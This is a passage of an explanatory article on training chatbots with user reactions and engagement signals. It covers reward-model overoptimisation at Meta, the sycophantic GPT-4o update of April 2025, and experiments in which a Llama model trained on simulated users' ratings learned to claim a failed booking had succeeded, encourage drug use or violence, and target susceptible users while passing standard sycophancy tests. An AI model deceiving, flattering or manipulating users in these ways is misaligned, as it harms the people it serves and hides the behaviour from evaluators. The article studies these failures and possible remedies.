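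They kept only two of these, continuing and the thumbs-up, and used the predictions to help choose examples for fine-tuning rather than as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The system generated several responses to a real prompt and kept the best one if its score passed a threshold. A flawed signal can do less damage here because it only chooses among a few responses, whereas reinforcement learning optimises the model against it for thousands of steps.

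The team gives four reasons for the restriction:

- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and farewells are common.
- Some kinds of conversation attract far more reactions than others, so a model can predict reactions by recognising romantic role-play, for instance, without judging the response.
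- The prediction depends too much on the user's mood in earlier messages.

Annotators' comparisons had problems too. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the labels on fixed conversations in its latest batch, but with only 56–58% in the next three batches, so it needed new labels to maintain its agreement with annotators.

The team also saw overoptimisation in a live product. Version 12 beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts under the reward model for user traffic, above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% under the reward model for internal traffic. In live use, the measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The 65% limit rests mainly on one failure, but comparing two reward models takes little extra work, and other developers could do the same.

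Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The largest gain on the measure that fell for version 12 was 19.4%. As with Twitter's feed, more engagement doesn't show that people would, on reflection, choose to spend their time this way.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

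OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could also worsen sycophancy in some cases.

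The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also used in training. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good.

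OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results are positive.

### Targeting susceptible users

Average satisfaction can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, which learns from individual examples labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. After each round, they had the new model talk to more simulated users and trained the next version on those users' ratings.

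Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model already had safety training. In one task, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy-style task, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval.

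The researchers then had only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in their conversations, while giving the others appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

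All the users in these experiments were simulated. The susceptible ones had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify than most real people would be. The experiments therefore can't show how often this happens in practice, but they show that a chatbot can learn to target a small group without anyone intending it, and that a test may miss the behaviour if its prompts contain no signs of vulnerability.

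### Could click corrections work for reactions?

Several methods for correcting clicks have an equivalent for chat reactions, but the two Meta teams report trying only some of them.

| Method for clicks | Equivalent for reactions | Use in the Meta studies |
|---|---|---|
| Combine clicks with relevance grades | Add rewards based on annotators' judgements | Both |
| Control for presentation | Check for effects of length, emojis and set phrases | Both |
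| Compare items only within one query | Compare reactions to different responses to the same prompt | Simulated with annotators' comparisons, not reactions |
| Inverse propensity scoring | Weight reactions by how likely users are to react at that point | Not reported |
| Two-tower model | Model conversation type and timing separately, then drop that part | Not reported |
| Random swaps | Ask for ratings at random points | Not reported |

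The controls for presentation only partly worked. When Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the language model's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that it was copying emojis from earlier in the conversations, so they began cleaning the training prompts as well.

Inverse propensity scoring would address the clustering of reactions at the end of conversations. If users react to 2% of good responses at the end and 0.2% of equally good ones earlier, each earlier reaction should count ten times as much. But a chatbot's response can change its own propensity by saying goodbye and bringing on the end of the conversation, whereas a web page has no such effect on its position in search results. The developer would therefore have to estimate the propensity from what came before the response,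 such as whether the user had just said thanks. The weights would also add noise to a signal that is already rare.

A two-tower model seems a better first experiment because it could account for the difference between romantic role-play and a request for a recipe without large weights. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would also help because it would reach people who seldom react on their own, although some would decline.

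None of these methods helps when users misjudge the response itself. A traveller may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that claims to have booked a flight, and only the airline's records would show that the booking doesn't exist.
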